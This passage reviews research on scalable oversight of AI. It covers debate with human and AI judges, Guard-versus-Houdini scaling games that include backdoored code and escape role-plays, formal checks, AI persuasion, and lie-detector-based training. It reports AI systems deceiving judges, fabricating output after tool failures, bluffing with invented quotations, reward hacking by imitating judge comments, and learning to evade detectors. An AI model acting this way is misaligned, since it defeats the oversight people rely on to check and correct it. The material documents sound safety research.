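Carro and colleagues claim that reading a debate on one question helps people answer a related one. A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. For example, after a debate about the supersonic ban, they might be asked whether a fatal accident in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Before reading the debate, 50.6% were right about the question it covered, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the related question.

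The p-value for this result, comparing the 58.4% with guessing and correcting for the other tests, is 1.0. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, still too high to rule out chance. The rise from 50.6% is no stronger evidence, because the questions after the debate were different from those before it and may have been easier.

The paper's other argument is that accuracy on the related question was almost identical to accuracy on the question people had just read about. But the uncertainty range for that comparison includes a drop of as much as 13 points, which would wipe out most of the improvement in the main experiment. The experiment was too small to show that the benefit carries over, though it may well do so, since someone who learns that Concorde flew passengers has learned something useful about the accident.

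On the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved significantly as a judge, but several other AI judges did not improve or got worse, so the paper's title is a little too broad.

### Why 88% became 58%

Stronger liars may explain part of the drop from the 2024 figure, since Claude Opus 4.5 is a far better model than GPT-4-Turbo, but too much else changed to blame the whole drop on them. The earlier judges had passed a screening, had practised for weeks and could rely on verified quotations. The later judges judged one debate each, with no quotations. Their starting accuracy was nearly 20 points lower, and about half of them arrived with a false belief about the subject. Giving the 2026 judges links to reliable sources would be a good way to find out how much of the gap comes from the missing evidence.

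### Checking an AI that is usually right

In all the experiments so far, the judge knew that an adviser might be lying and that either side was equally likely to be right. People who use AI at work, by contrast, usually see a correct answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this situation with 106 freelancers from the United Kingdom. Each had 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

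The list made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4 on its own was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted every answer would have done at least as well as one who spent 16 hours on research.

The worst result was on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, where people became more confident in its answers after seeing them, and more confident again after researching them. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research wasn't useless. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions about its wrong answers would have pointed a non-expert towards the mistake.

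Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who chatted with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own 75%. The experiment included no rebuttals, so it is a weak test of debate.

Nobody told GPT-4 to deceive in these experiments, so its mistakes were honest, and no opponent argued against it. The results therefore don't show that debate would fail, but they support Sudhir and colleagues' warning that a judge who simply believes the AI can still look accurate. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this kind of deference explains an influential earlier result, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions in that experiment,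 people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right, which is consistent with people deferring to it only when they didn't know the answer.

They know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by reading the answer a leading AI would choose to give. Comparing debate with a consultant who lies half the time is an easier test for debate to pass, but a reasonable one for anyone worried about an AI that has learned to lie.

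### Which questions did the liars win?

With debate accuracy at 88%, the dishonest side won 12% of the debates. For training, it matters whether those wins were spread evenly over all kinds of question or concentrated on a few.

None of these experiments shows which of the two is closer to the truth. Khan and colleagues read the mistaken verdicts and report that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotations. They don't break the mistakes down by kind of question in their main results. Michael and colleagues come a little closer, with a list of causes that includes questions that turned on fine differences of meaning (8% of the mistaken debates) and answers that the story only implied (4%). Another 13% involved a faulty question, so some of the liars' wins weren't due to deception.

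In the 2022 experiment with rebuttals, Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of the arguments and noticed that writers defending a wrong answer were at a strong disadvantage on questions of fact. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides looked more evenly matched. This was an impression of the arguments rather than a measurement of judges' errors. The two later reading experiments kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to find the answer unambiguous. This filtering makes it possible to measure accuracy, but it probably removes many of the questions on which a liar would do best.

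The deceivers also had little chance to learn where the judges were weak.

| Experiment | Deceiver | How the deceiver could improve | Wrong verdicts after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Freelance writers | Bonuses for fooling judges, and feedback once | 20.7% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly experienced debaters | A leaderboard, and the result of every debate | 16% |
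| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts | 12% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None beyond its instructions | 42.4% |

No team trained an AI deceiver on the judges' verdicts. The deceivers also couldn't choose their questions, because the researchers assigned them a false answer to defend. An AI that lies only when it expects to succeed would have a higher success rate than any in the table.

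Judges can protect themselves to some extent by rejecting answers they aren't sure about. When Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Out of 100 questions, the judge would then accept about four wrong answers instead of twelve. The same approach worked less well in 2026, when judges who were at least 85% confident were still wrong a quarter of the time. It also works only if judges tend to be unsure when a dishonest adviser fools them. A model rewarded only for confident approval would learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

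Researchers could look for weak spots by having several people judge separate debates on the same question. If liars had a 12% chance of fooling a judge on every question, four judges of the same question would all be wrong only about once in 4,800 questions, so even one such question among a few dozen would be strong evidence of a weak spot. But this would find only the weak spots that untrained deceivers happen to hit. Michael and colleagues suspected that there might be strong dishonest strategies that their own debaters had missed or given up on too soon. They thought searching for these might be practical only with AI debaters good enough to put real pressure on the judges.

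## Whether detection keeps up as the deceiver grows more capable

Developers want helpers for when the AIs they oversee are more capable than any human judge. Whether judges catch more or fewer lies as deceivers improve therefore matters more than how many they catch today. If a method catches 90% of lies now but loses ten percentage points with each new generation of models, after three generations it will catch 60%, fewer than a method that stays at 70%.

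The beginner's loss at chess suggests that a large skill gap hurts the judge, but measuring a trend takes many deceivers and judges of different abilities. Language models make this easy because researchers can test each model as a deceiver against every other model as a judge.

### Ratings for overseers and deceivers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested whether oversight keeps up with more capable models, using up to 14 models in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep oversight working and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. Every model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. The ratings work as they do in chess, so a Guard rated 400 points below a Houdini wins 1 game in 11 (9.1%).

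The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, roughly measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. A 400-point lead in general ability may not produce an equal lead in a particular game. In tic-tac-toe, for example, extra intelligence gives no advantage once both sides play perfectly. The team therefore measured how quickly each role's rating rises with general ability. If the Guard's rating rises faster than its opponent's, oversight gets easier as both sides improve together.

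| Game | The Houdini's task | What more general ability does | Guard's success when 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote to eliminate suspects | Helps both roles, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of the wrong answer against an opponent | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Helps both roles, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
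| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Helps the Guard, with little effect on the Houdini | 9.4% |

The success rates already assume the best use of chained oversight, in which Guards of increasing ability work in steps. They would fall further if the gap in ability were wider.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but its large lead is misleading because a Guard who plays at random almost never wins the other three.

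These figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended straight lines beyond their data and assumed that neither role's rating would level off.

The code game shows how such a line can mislead. The Houdini had to add a fault that passed the program's ordinary tests but gave a wrong result on one chosen input. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked. Among the faults that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to get past the Guard. Once all models can write working faults, this source of improvement will run out, and the Houdini's line may flatten. The game also overstates the Guard's skill, because the Guard wins by flagging a faulty program and loses nothing for flagging a sound one.

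The lines for debaters and escaping AIs may not stay flat either. In the wargames, another model narrated and decided who won, and the escaping AIs used much the same strategies whatever their ability. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive rather than training them to do it, so the lines may be flat because stronger models hadn't yet learned to use their extra ability.

### Overseeing in small steps

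Engels and colleagues also worked out when it helps to oversee a far more capable AI through a chain of AIs, each overseeing a slightly more capable successor. Yudkowsky criticised this kind of chain.

Let A be the target AI's lead over the first Guard in general ability, and D its lead in the game. If both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

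[1 + 10^((D − A + A/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

If the target is 1,000 points ahead of the Guard in general ability but only 400 points ahead in the game, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With five steps, each Guard faces an AI only 200 points above it in general ability. The Guard is then 400 points ahead in the game and wins 90.9% of the time. All five steps must succeed, so the overall probability of success is 0.909⁵, or 62%.

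The chain works here because the game strongly favours the Guard when the two sides are equally able. Suppose instead that the game favours neither side, and that the target is 400 points ahead in both general ability and the game. One step still succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 5.8% of the time. Splitting the work into steps therefore depends on detection already having an advantage.

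The best number of steps increased with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a moderate gap and one for a large gap, because the Houdini's rating rises faster than the Guard's and eventually exceeds it.

The calculation assumes that an AI that loses to its Guard can be the next trusted Guard. But catching a model hiding a fault doesn't make it honest, so developers would have to correct its behaviour and know that they had succeeded. The formula also treats the steps as independent. If the first Guard misses a habit of lying about one kind of question, the next Guard may have the same habit and no reason to report it.

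Even with a reliable chain, the chance of keeping control shrinks each time developers repeat the process, as Engels and colleagues point out. If each round carried a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of having lost it would reach 50% after 69 rounds.

### Lacking information and lacking skill

An earlier study of debate helps explain why a judge might do little better than guessing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered maths, logic, science and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so its only possible disadvantage was ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model,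 to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. When they couldn't see the article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone, though judges who could read the article directly did better still.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), but Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't clearly improve (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did worse. This suggests that the results with hidden stories may not carry over to judges who lack skill rather than information.

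With stronger debaters, judges became somewhat more accurate on the tasks with hidden articles, but the trend on the other tasks was unclear. Khan and colleagues had found a larger benefit on a single reading task. Neither extra rounds of debate nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argues for the answer it thinks is right. The adviser, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the correct answer 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only from the adviser tended to believe it even when it was wrong. With an opponent present, they noticed its mistakes much more often but also rejected more of its correct answers. If developers trained on these verdicts, debate would therefore reinforce fewer of the adviser's errors.

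No people judged these debates, and nobody trained the debaters to win. Their ordinary training also encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. The debaters were weak models by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more useful for comparing kinds of task than for predicting current accuracy.

Judges do far worse when no one argues against a persuasive case. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had four models write explanations for wrong verdicts on exam questions, then tested all 16 pairings of writer and reader. Reading these explanations lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from nearly 70% to about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The more capable readers were only slightly harder to mislead.

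The more capable writers appeared to be less successful deceivers, partly because GPT-3.5 more often refused to defend the wrong verdict. It refused in 15.8% of the explanations that the team checked, compared with 4.2% to 5.5% for the other models. The trend was much weaker once the refusals were removed. The instructions also told the writer that its verdict had already been proven correct, so some of the explanations may have been sincere. The smallest readers gave in to a bare assertion almost as readily as to an argument, so their errors are weak evidence of the writer's skill.

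Other studies disagree about the direction of the trend. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), larger models were better at producing deceptive arguments on request. Among Qwen models, the share of responses that counted as deceptive rose from 66.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 79.2% for one with 14 billion. As a judge, GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate than its smaller version, but its lead narrowed when reasoning models had written the arguments. The judge in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

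### Checks that don't depend on a clever judge

On some tasks, people can detect deception without following the deceiver's reasoning. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns an instruction into small factual questions and answers them from the record of what an AI agent did. Software then proves whether the answers satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March and a flight that arrives on 16 March. The booking passes the budget rule but fails the date rule. A persuasive explanation from the agent can't change that result, because the rule only compares the two dates.

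Their main test of deception used 200 tasks in which an agent had to read a file and write something based on it. The researchers ran each task once with working tools and once with tools that returned errors or irrelevant text. In one case, an agent couldn't open a briefing on media ethics but wrote a confident policy memo about it anyway. An ordinary AI judge rated the memo honest because it was coherent. The formal check classified it as deceptive because a tool had failed, the agent had still given a substantial answer, and it hadn't told the user about the problem.

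Ordinary AI judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about agents with 7 billion parameters, but only 62% to 71% of the time about agents with 72 billion. With formal checks, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%. A judge with 7 billion parameters could classify the work of an agent ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. This is the trend that scalable oversight needs, but the test was unusually suited to the method. An agent counted as deceptive if it gave a substantial answer after its tools broke and didn't disclose the failure. One of the formal rules is almost identical to that definition, so the software was checking for nearly the same thing that determined the correct answers.

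The advantage was smaller on VitaBench, which tests agents on complicated errands such as ordering food and arranging travel. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, formal checks were right about the largest Qwen agent 64% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary verdict. The 64% was the formal checks' lowest score for any agent on VitaBench. Three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct labels by vote, so some labels may be wrong.

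Formal checks suit tasks where the agent can't tamper with the record and people can write the rules in advance. They can show whether an agent stayed within a budget, kept to a schedule, opened a file or ran a test. In alignment research, they could confirm that an experiment took place and that the reported number matches the log. They couldn't show that the experiment measured the right thing, which a reviewer would need to know about much of the sabotaged research that auditors missed.

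A language model still has to choose the questions and answer those that require reading, such as whether a file is relevant to the task. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these steps. A more capable deceiver could get around the software by misleading the model that reads the file, or by doing harm that no rule covers.

### How people compare with AI persuaders

Human judges don't become more capable each time developers release a new model. The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) give some idea of how persuasive AI has already become. They involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with an AI or human persuader, typically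 for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change in people's views, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

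The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. No debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, compared with the control group.

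The researchers didn't separately test whether AI is better at persuading people of falsehoods. The persuaders argued for a charity and for policies on which reasonable people disagree. But the researchers did fact-check the persuaders' claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

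This is worrying for unaided judges, but it is weaker evidence about judges with help, because each person heard only one side. An opponent might have pointed out the inaccurate claims, and an AI opponent would presumably be just as persuasive.

One result suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies is a practical defence. Without limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Debate protocols already limit how much each side can write, and this result supports keeping those limits tight. However, tight limits also make it harder for the honest side to explain a difficult point, and an AI that is only as persuasive as a champion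 debater can still mislead people.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters more for elections than for oversight, because a judge usually approves a piece of work soon after reading about it.

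### If the helper grows more capable too

Optimists reply that a helper copied from the deceiver will improve along with it. A new model that is better at inventing misleading arguments should also be better at recognizing them and explaining their flaws in plain language.

The reply assumes that the helper will use this ability to help the judge. A helper capable enough to expose the deceiver is also capable enough to mislead the judge, for example by reporting a trivial error and staying silent about a serious one. If developers already knew how to build an honest AI that capable, they could give it the original task and wouldn't need to oversee a dishonest one.

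Debate avoids this circularity by relying on rivalry. Bob doesn't have to be honest as long as he wants to beat Alice and exposing her is the best way to do it. But Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The argument for debate depends on Bob being as capable as Alice, but if he is a copy of the same model, he is likely to share her goals, which makes it easier for them to have a common interest.

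Another option is to use a weaker helper that developers have better reason to trust. Weak wardens did well in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, though they may not do as well on technical arguments. Lie detectors that read a model's activations might keep pace as deceivers improve, since *Did you lie?* (2026) found that they work better on more capable models. But their accuracy dropped sharply on models that researchers had trained to deceive.

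Qiu and colleagues try to reduce the need for trust by scoring answers according to how well they predict other answers. In their method, called peer prediction, a small "expert" model guesses what one AI will answer, then reads another AI's answer and guesses again. The second AI's score is

log P(first AI's answer, after reading) − log P(first AI's answer, before reading).

Suppose the expert first gives the first AI's actual answer a probability of 0.5, then raises it to 0.8 after reading the second AI's answer. The second AI earns log 0.8 − log 0.5, or 0.47. If its answer were misleading and the expert lowered the probability to 0.4, the second AI would lose 0.22. The expert doesn't need to know the truth, and it earns its own reward for accurate predictions, so it has a reason to report them honestly.

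In the experiments, this method resisted deception better as the gap between the expert and the other models widened, even when the other models were more than 100 times the expert's size. AI judges usually become easier to deceive as deceivers grow. In another test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be untruthful, then retrained it using rewards from an expert with only 0.135 billion. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost.

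The theory behind the method shows that honesty is each model's best strategy when the others are honest. It also shows that no other stable arrangement scores higher, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest one that scores just as high. If every model followed the same system of lies, an expert that knew the system could still use one lie to help predict the next. The method also rewards models for reporting what they believe, so a mistake they all share could earn a high score.

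## Whether training against a detector produces honesty or hidden deception

Qiu and colleagues turned a test of honesty into a reward. This places greater demands on the test than using it to check an AI. When developers check an AI, they run a detector on its answers and decide what to do about any alarm, but the AI stays the same. In training, the detector's result becomes part of the reward, and the AI learns to do more of whatever earned it. Training can therefore reinforce lies that the detector misses as well as honest answers.

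Suppose that out of 100 answers a model gives 50 honest ones, 45 lies that the detector catches and 5 lies that it misses (invented figures). Training first gets rid of the caught lies. That leaves 5 lies in 55 answers, or 9%, so the model is far more honest than before. But suppose the judge likes the remaining lies better than the truth, and each further round of training doubles their number relative to honest answers. After *n* rounds, the ratio of lies to honest answers is

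(5/50) × 2^*n*.

After four rounds, 62% of the answers are lies, and after seven rounds, 93% are. The detector catches none of them, so developers who relied on it would think the model had stopped lying.

Lies that the model never produces can't spread like this, and developers can limit how far training moves the model. Several recent experiments show how much protection that gives when the reward depends on a debate or a lie detector.

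### Better verdicts from a critic

A debate can improve a model only if it first improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, measured those verdicts without training any model on them. A strong AI, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was right. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers that software could check.

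The baseline for debate was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. Because the proposer was not assigned a wrong answer to defend, this baseline was stronger than those in most earlier experiments.

The researchers wanted a score that a judge couldn't raise by accepting everything. For each type of verdict, they combined precision *P* (the share of those verdicts that were right) with recall *R* (the share of the relevant answers that the judge identified):

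F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They then averaged the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but an average F1 of 41%.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
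| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Evaluating work was easier than producing it for every pair, as Leike had hoped. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked an answer. Debate still failed for two of the pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

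The judges in those pairs also often stopped checking for themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The judges that benefited from debate tested the critic's objections. The experiment can't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's diligence matters more, because it had only five pairs and the same two lacked both.

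Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the most important improvement for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. But these critics had nothing to gain by misleading the judge, as they would in training.

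### Training with debate

Zachary Kenton led the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy with weak AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards the debaters for winning. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. Alice solved maths problems similar to those in a competition for strong American school students, and Bob wrote a critique of each solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stayed the same throughout and gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six verdicts accepted the solution, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

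When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. The judge's approval no longer tracked correctness, as also happened with human judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Alice had learned to add comments written to look like the judge's or a critic's, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

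With Bob, Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, and she didn't pick up the same tricks. A model that the team trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. Bob therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45,

or 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Two points is a small gain. The stability matters more, because developers use an AI judge when they have no right answers, and without those they can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training.

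Bob had to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This supports the hardening proposal's idea that a detector has to keep training against whatever the deceiver has learned.

The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction is easy to train away, and the result may not carry over to a model that has learned to deceive.

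### When the critic misleads the judge

Debate worked only after the team limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised him for going over. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

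Here the judge rejected good solutions, whereas the usual fear is that a judge will accept lies. If Alice loses whether or not she is right, she has no incentive to be right. The 150-word limit fixed this, but some subtle mistakes take more words than that to explain. The researchers would like a less restrictive method but don't yet have one.

Even with the limit, Bob wasn't an honest helper. Under one version of his instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions. He often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding reduced his reward. Many of his objections were useful, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, though these seldom swayed most of the judge's eight verdicts.

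Bob behaved worse in front of a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had fewer than fifty words for its verdict. He often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and he easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply undid much of the damage, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found no benefit from rebuttals, but its critics weren't trained to win. Replies seem to help more once the critic has learned to mislead.

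Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well, because although Alice's accuracy rose, Bob increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. They point out that the model could already solve most of the problems in that experiment's easier set. This may explain the difference, since a critic with few real mistakes to find has more reason to invent some, but neither experiment tested this.

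In another run, the team used the right answers to train Bob himself. He learned to label Alice's solutions accurately as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap on some tasks between recognising a flaw and explaining it.

Maths is a favourable subject for debate because a disputed step is either valid or not. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning in subjects without such a standard. They also don't fully understand which forms of exploitation debate prevents. About a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at the end, and an average can't show whether training had concentrated those errors on problems where Bob was weak.

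### Sending suspicious answers to expert reviewers

A lie detector doesn't have to persuade a judge with arguments. It can read an AI's internal activations and flag answers that look dishonest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a way of building one into training:

1. Expensive reviewers, who can recognise lies, label a small share of the examples (5% in most of the experiments).
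2. Developers train a detector on those labels.
3. Cheap reviewers, who tend to prefer a lie when they don't recognise it, compare the remaining answers. If the detector flags an answer, an expensive reviewer takes over.
4. The reviewers' choices train a reward model, which then trains the AI.

The tests used 65,000 examples, each with an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an AI that runs an entertainment app knows that the app has recommended unsuitable material to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

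A simple formula stood in for the reviewers. It valued an honest answer at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2. The method saves money on reviewers, but it leaves the incentive to lie in place. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

per lie. This is less than the 1 it would earn from honesty whenever *t* is above one third. A detector that caught half of all lies would therefore be good enough, as long as the model couldn't learn which half.

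Whether the model learned this depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score best, so it gets direct feedback on which lies the detector misses. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the model trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of its answers. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied in only 8%.

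The other algorithm, DPO, trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without having it generate new answers. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with any realistic detector. They lied somewhat more as the detector got worse, as if they were copying the reviewers' mistakes. But they seemed largely unable to tailor their lies to the detector.

Developers who chose DPO for the sake of honesty would have to give up some performance, because algorithms that let a model explore usually produce better models.

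Developers can also keep the model close to its starting point by training it on

reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought deception close to zero, while a small one produced a model that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether strong penalties are practical for the most advanced models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

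Most lies from the models that lied constantly scored just low enough to pass the detector, but many still scored higher than honest answers did. Developers could catch these by making the detector more sensitive, though it would then flag more honest answers as well. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, because a detector used to train a model is no longer an independent check on it.

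### Larger models and mismatched data

These results came from models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a method related to GRPO and keeping each model about equally close to its starting point. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's.

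The team ran few experiments on the largest model, but the trend holds without that model for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. Models from the Qwen family showed a similar, noisier trend. The 14% may overstate the problem, because the researchers counted a lie as detected only if the detector's score was above 0.999. A lower threshold would have caught some of the lies they counted as undetected. Another AI judged which answers were deceptive, and in the 2025 study its judgments had differed from people's about 9% of the time.

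Better detection explains only part of the improvement. With the less accurate detectors, larger reward models learned the cheap reviewers' preference for undetected lies better, which pushes the AI towards deception. This was offset because the larger AIs lied less before reinforcement learning began. If a future model started out more deceptive, keeping it close to its starting point would help less.

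The method failed when the detector's training data didn't match the data used to train the AI. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on other collections of true and false statements, then set each one to catch 90% of the lies in the main experiment.

| Model family | Honest answers flagged, matching data | Honest answers flagged, other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
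| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The expensive reviewers would have to read about 1,900 of every 100,000 honest answers from Qwen with a well-matched detector, and at least 43,000 with a mismatched one. The trained models didn't become much more deceptive in these tests, but the mismatched detector eliminated most of the reviewer time the method is meant to save.

The same problem arose when detectors were trained on answers by other AI models. They flagged more than half of the honest answers that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. The remedy is to train the detector on the model's own lies about the subjects that matter, which requires examples that someone has confirmed are lies.

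An expert reviewer could also reliably recognise the lies in these experiments, because each one contradicted something in the conversation. Reviewers of sabotaged research could not reliably identify the sabotage, and a detector trained on their labels would have learned their mistakes.

In both studies, the detector influenced only the reviewers' labels. Including its score directly in the reward would create more pressure to evade it. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which models trained this way could learn to hide deception from the detector, although a strong enough penalty prevented this.

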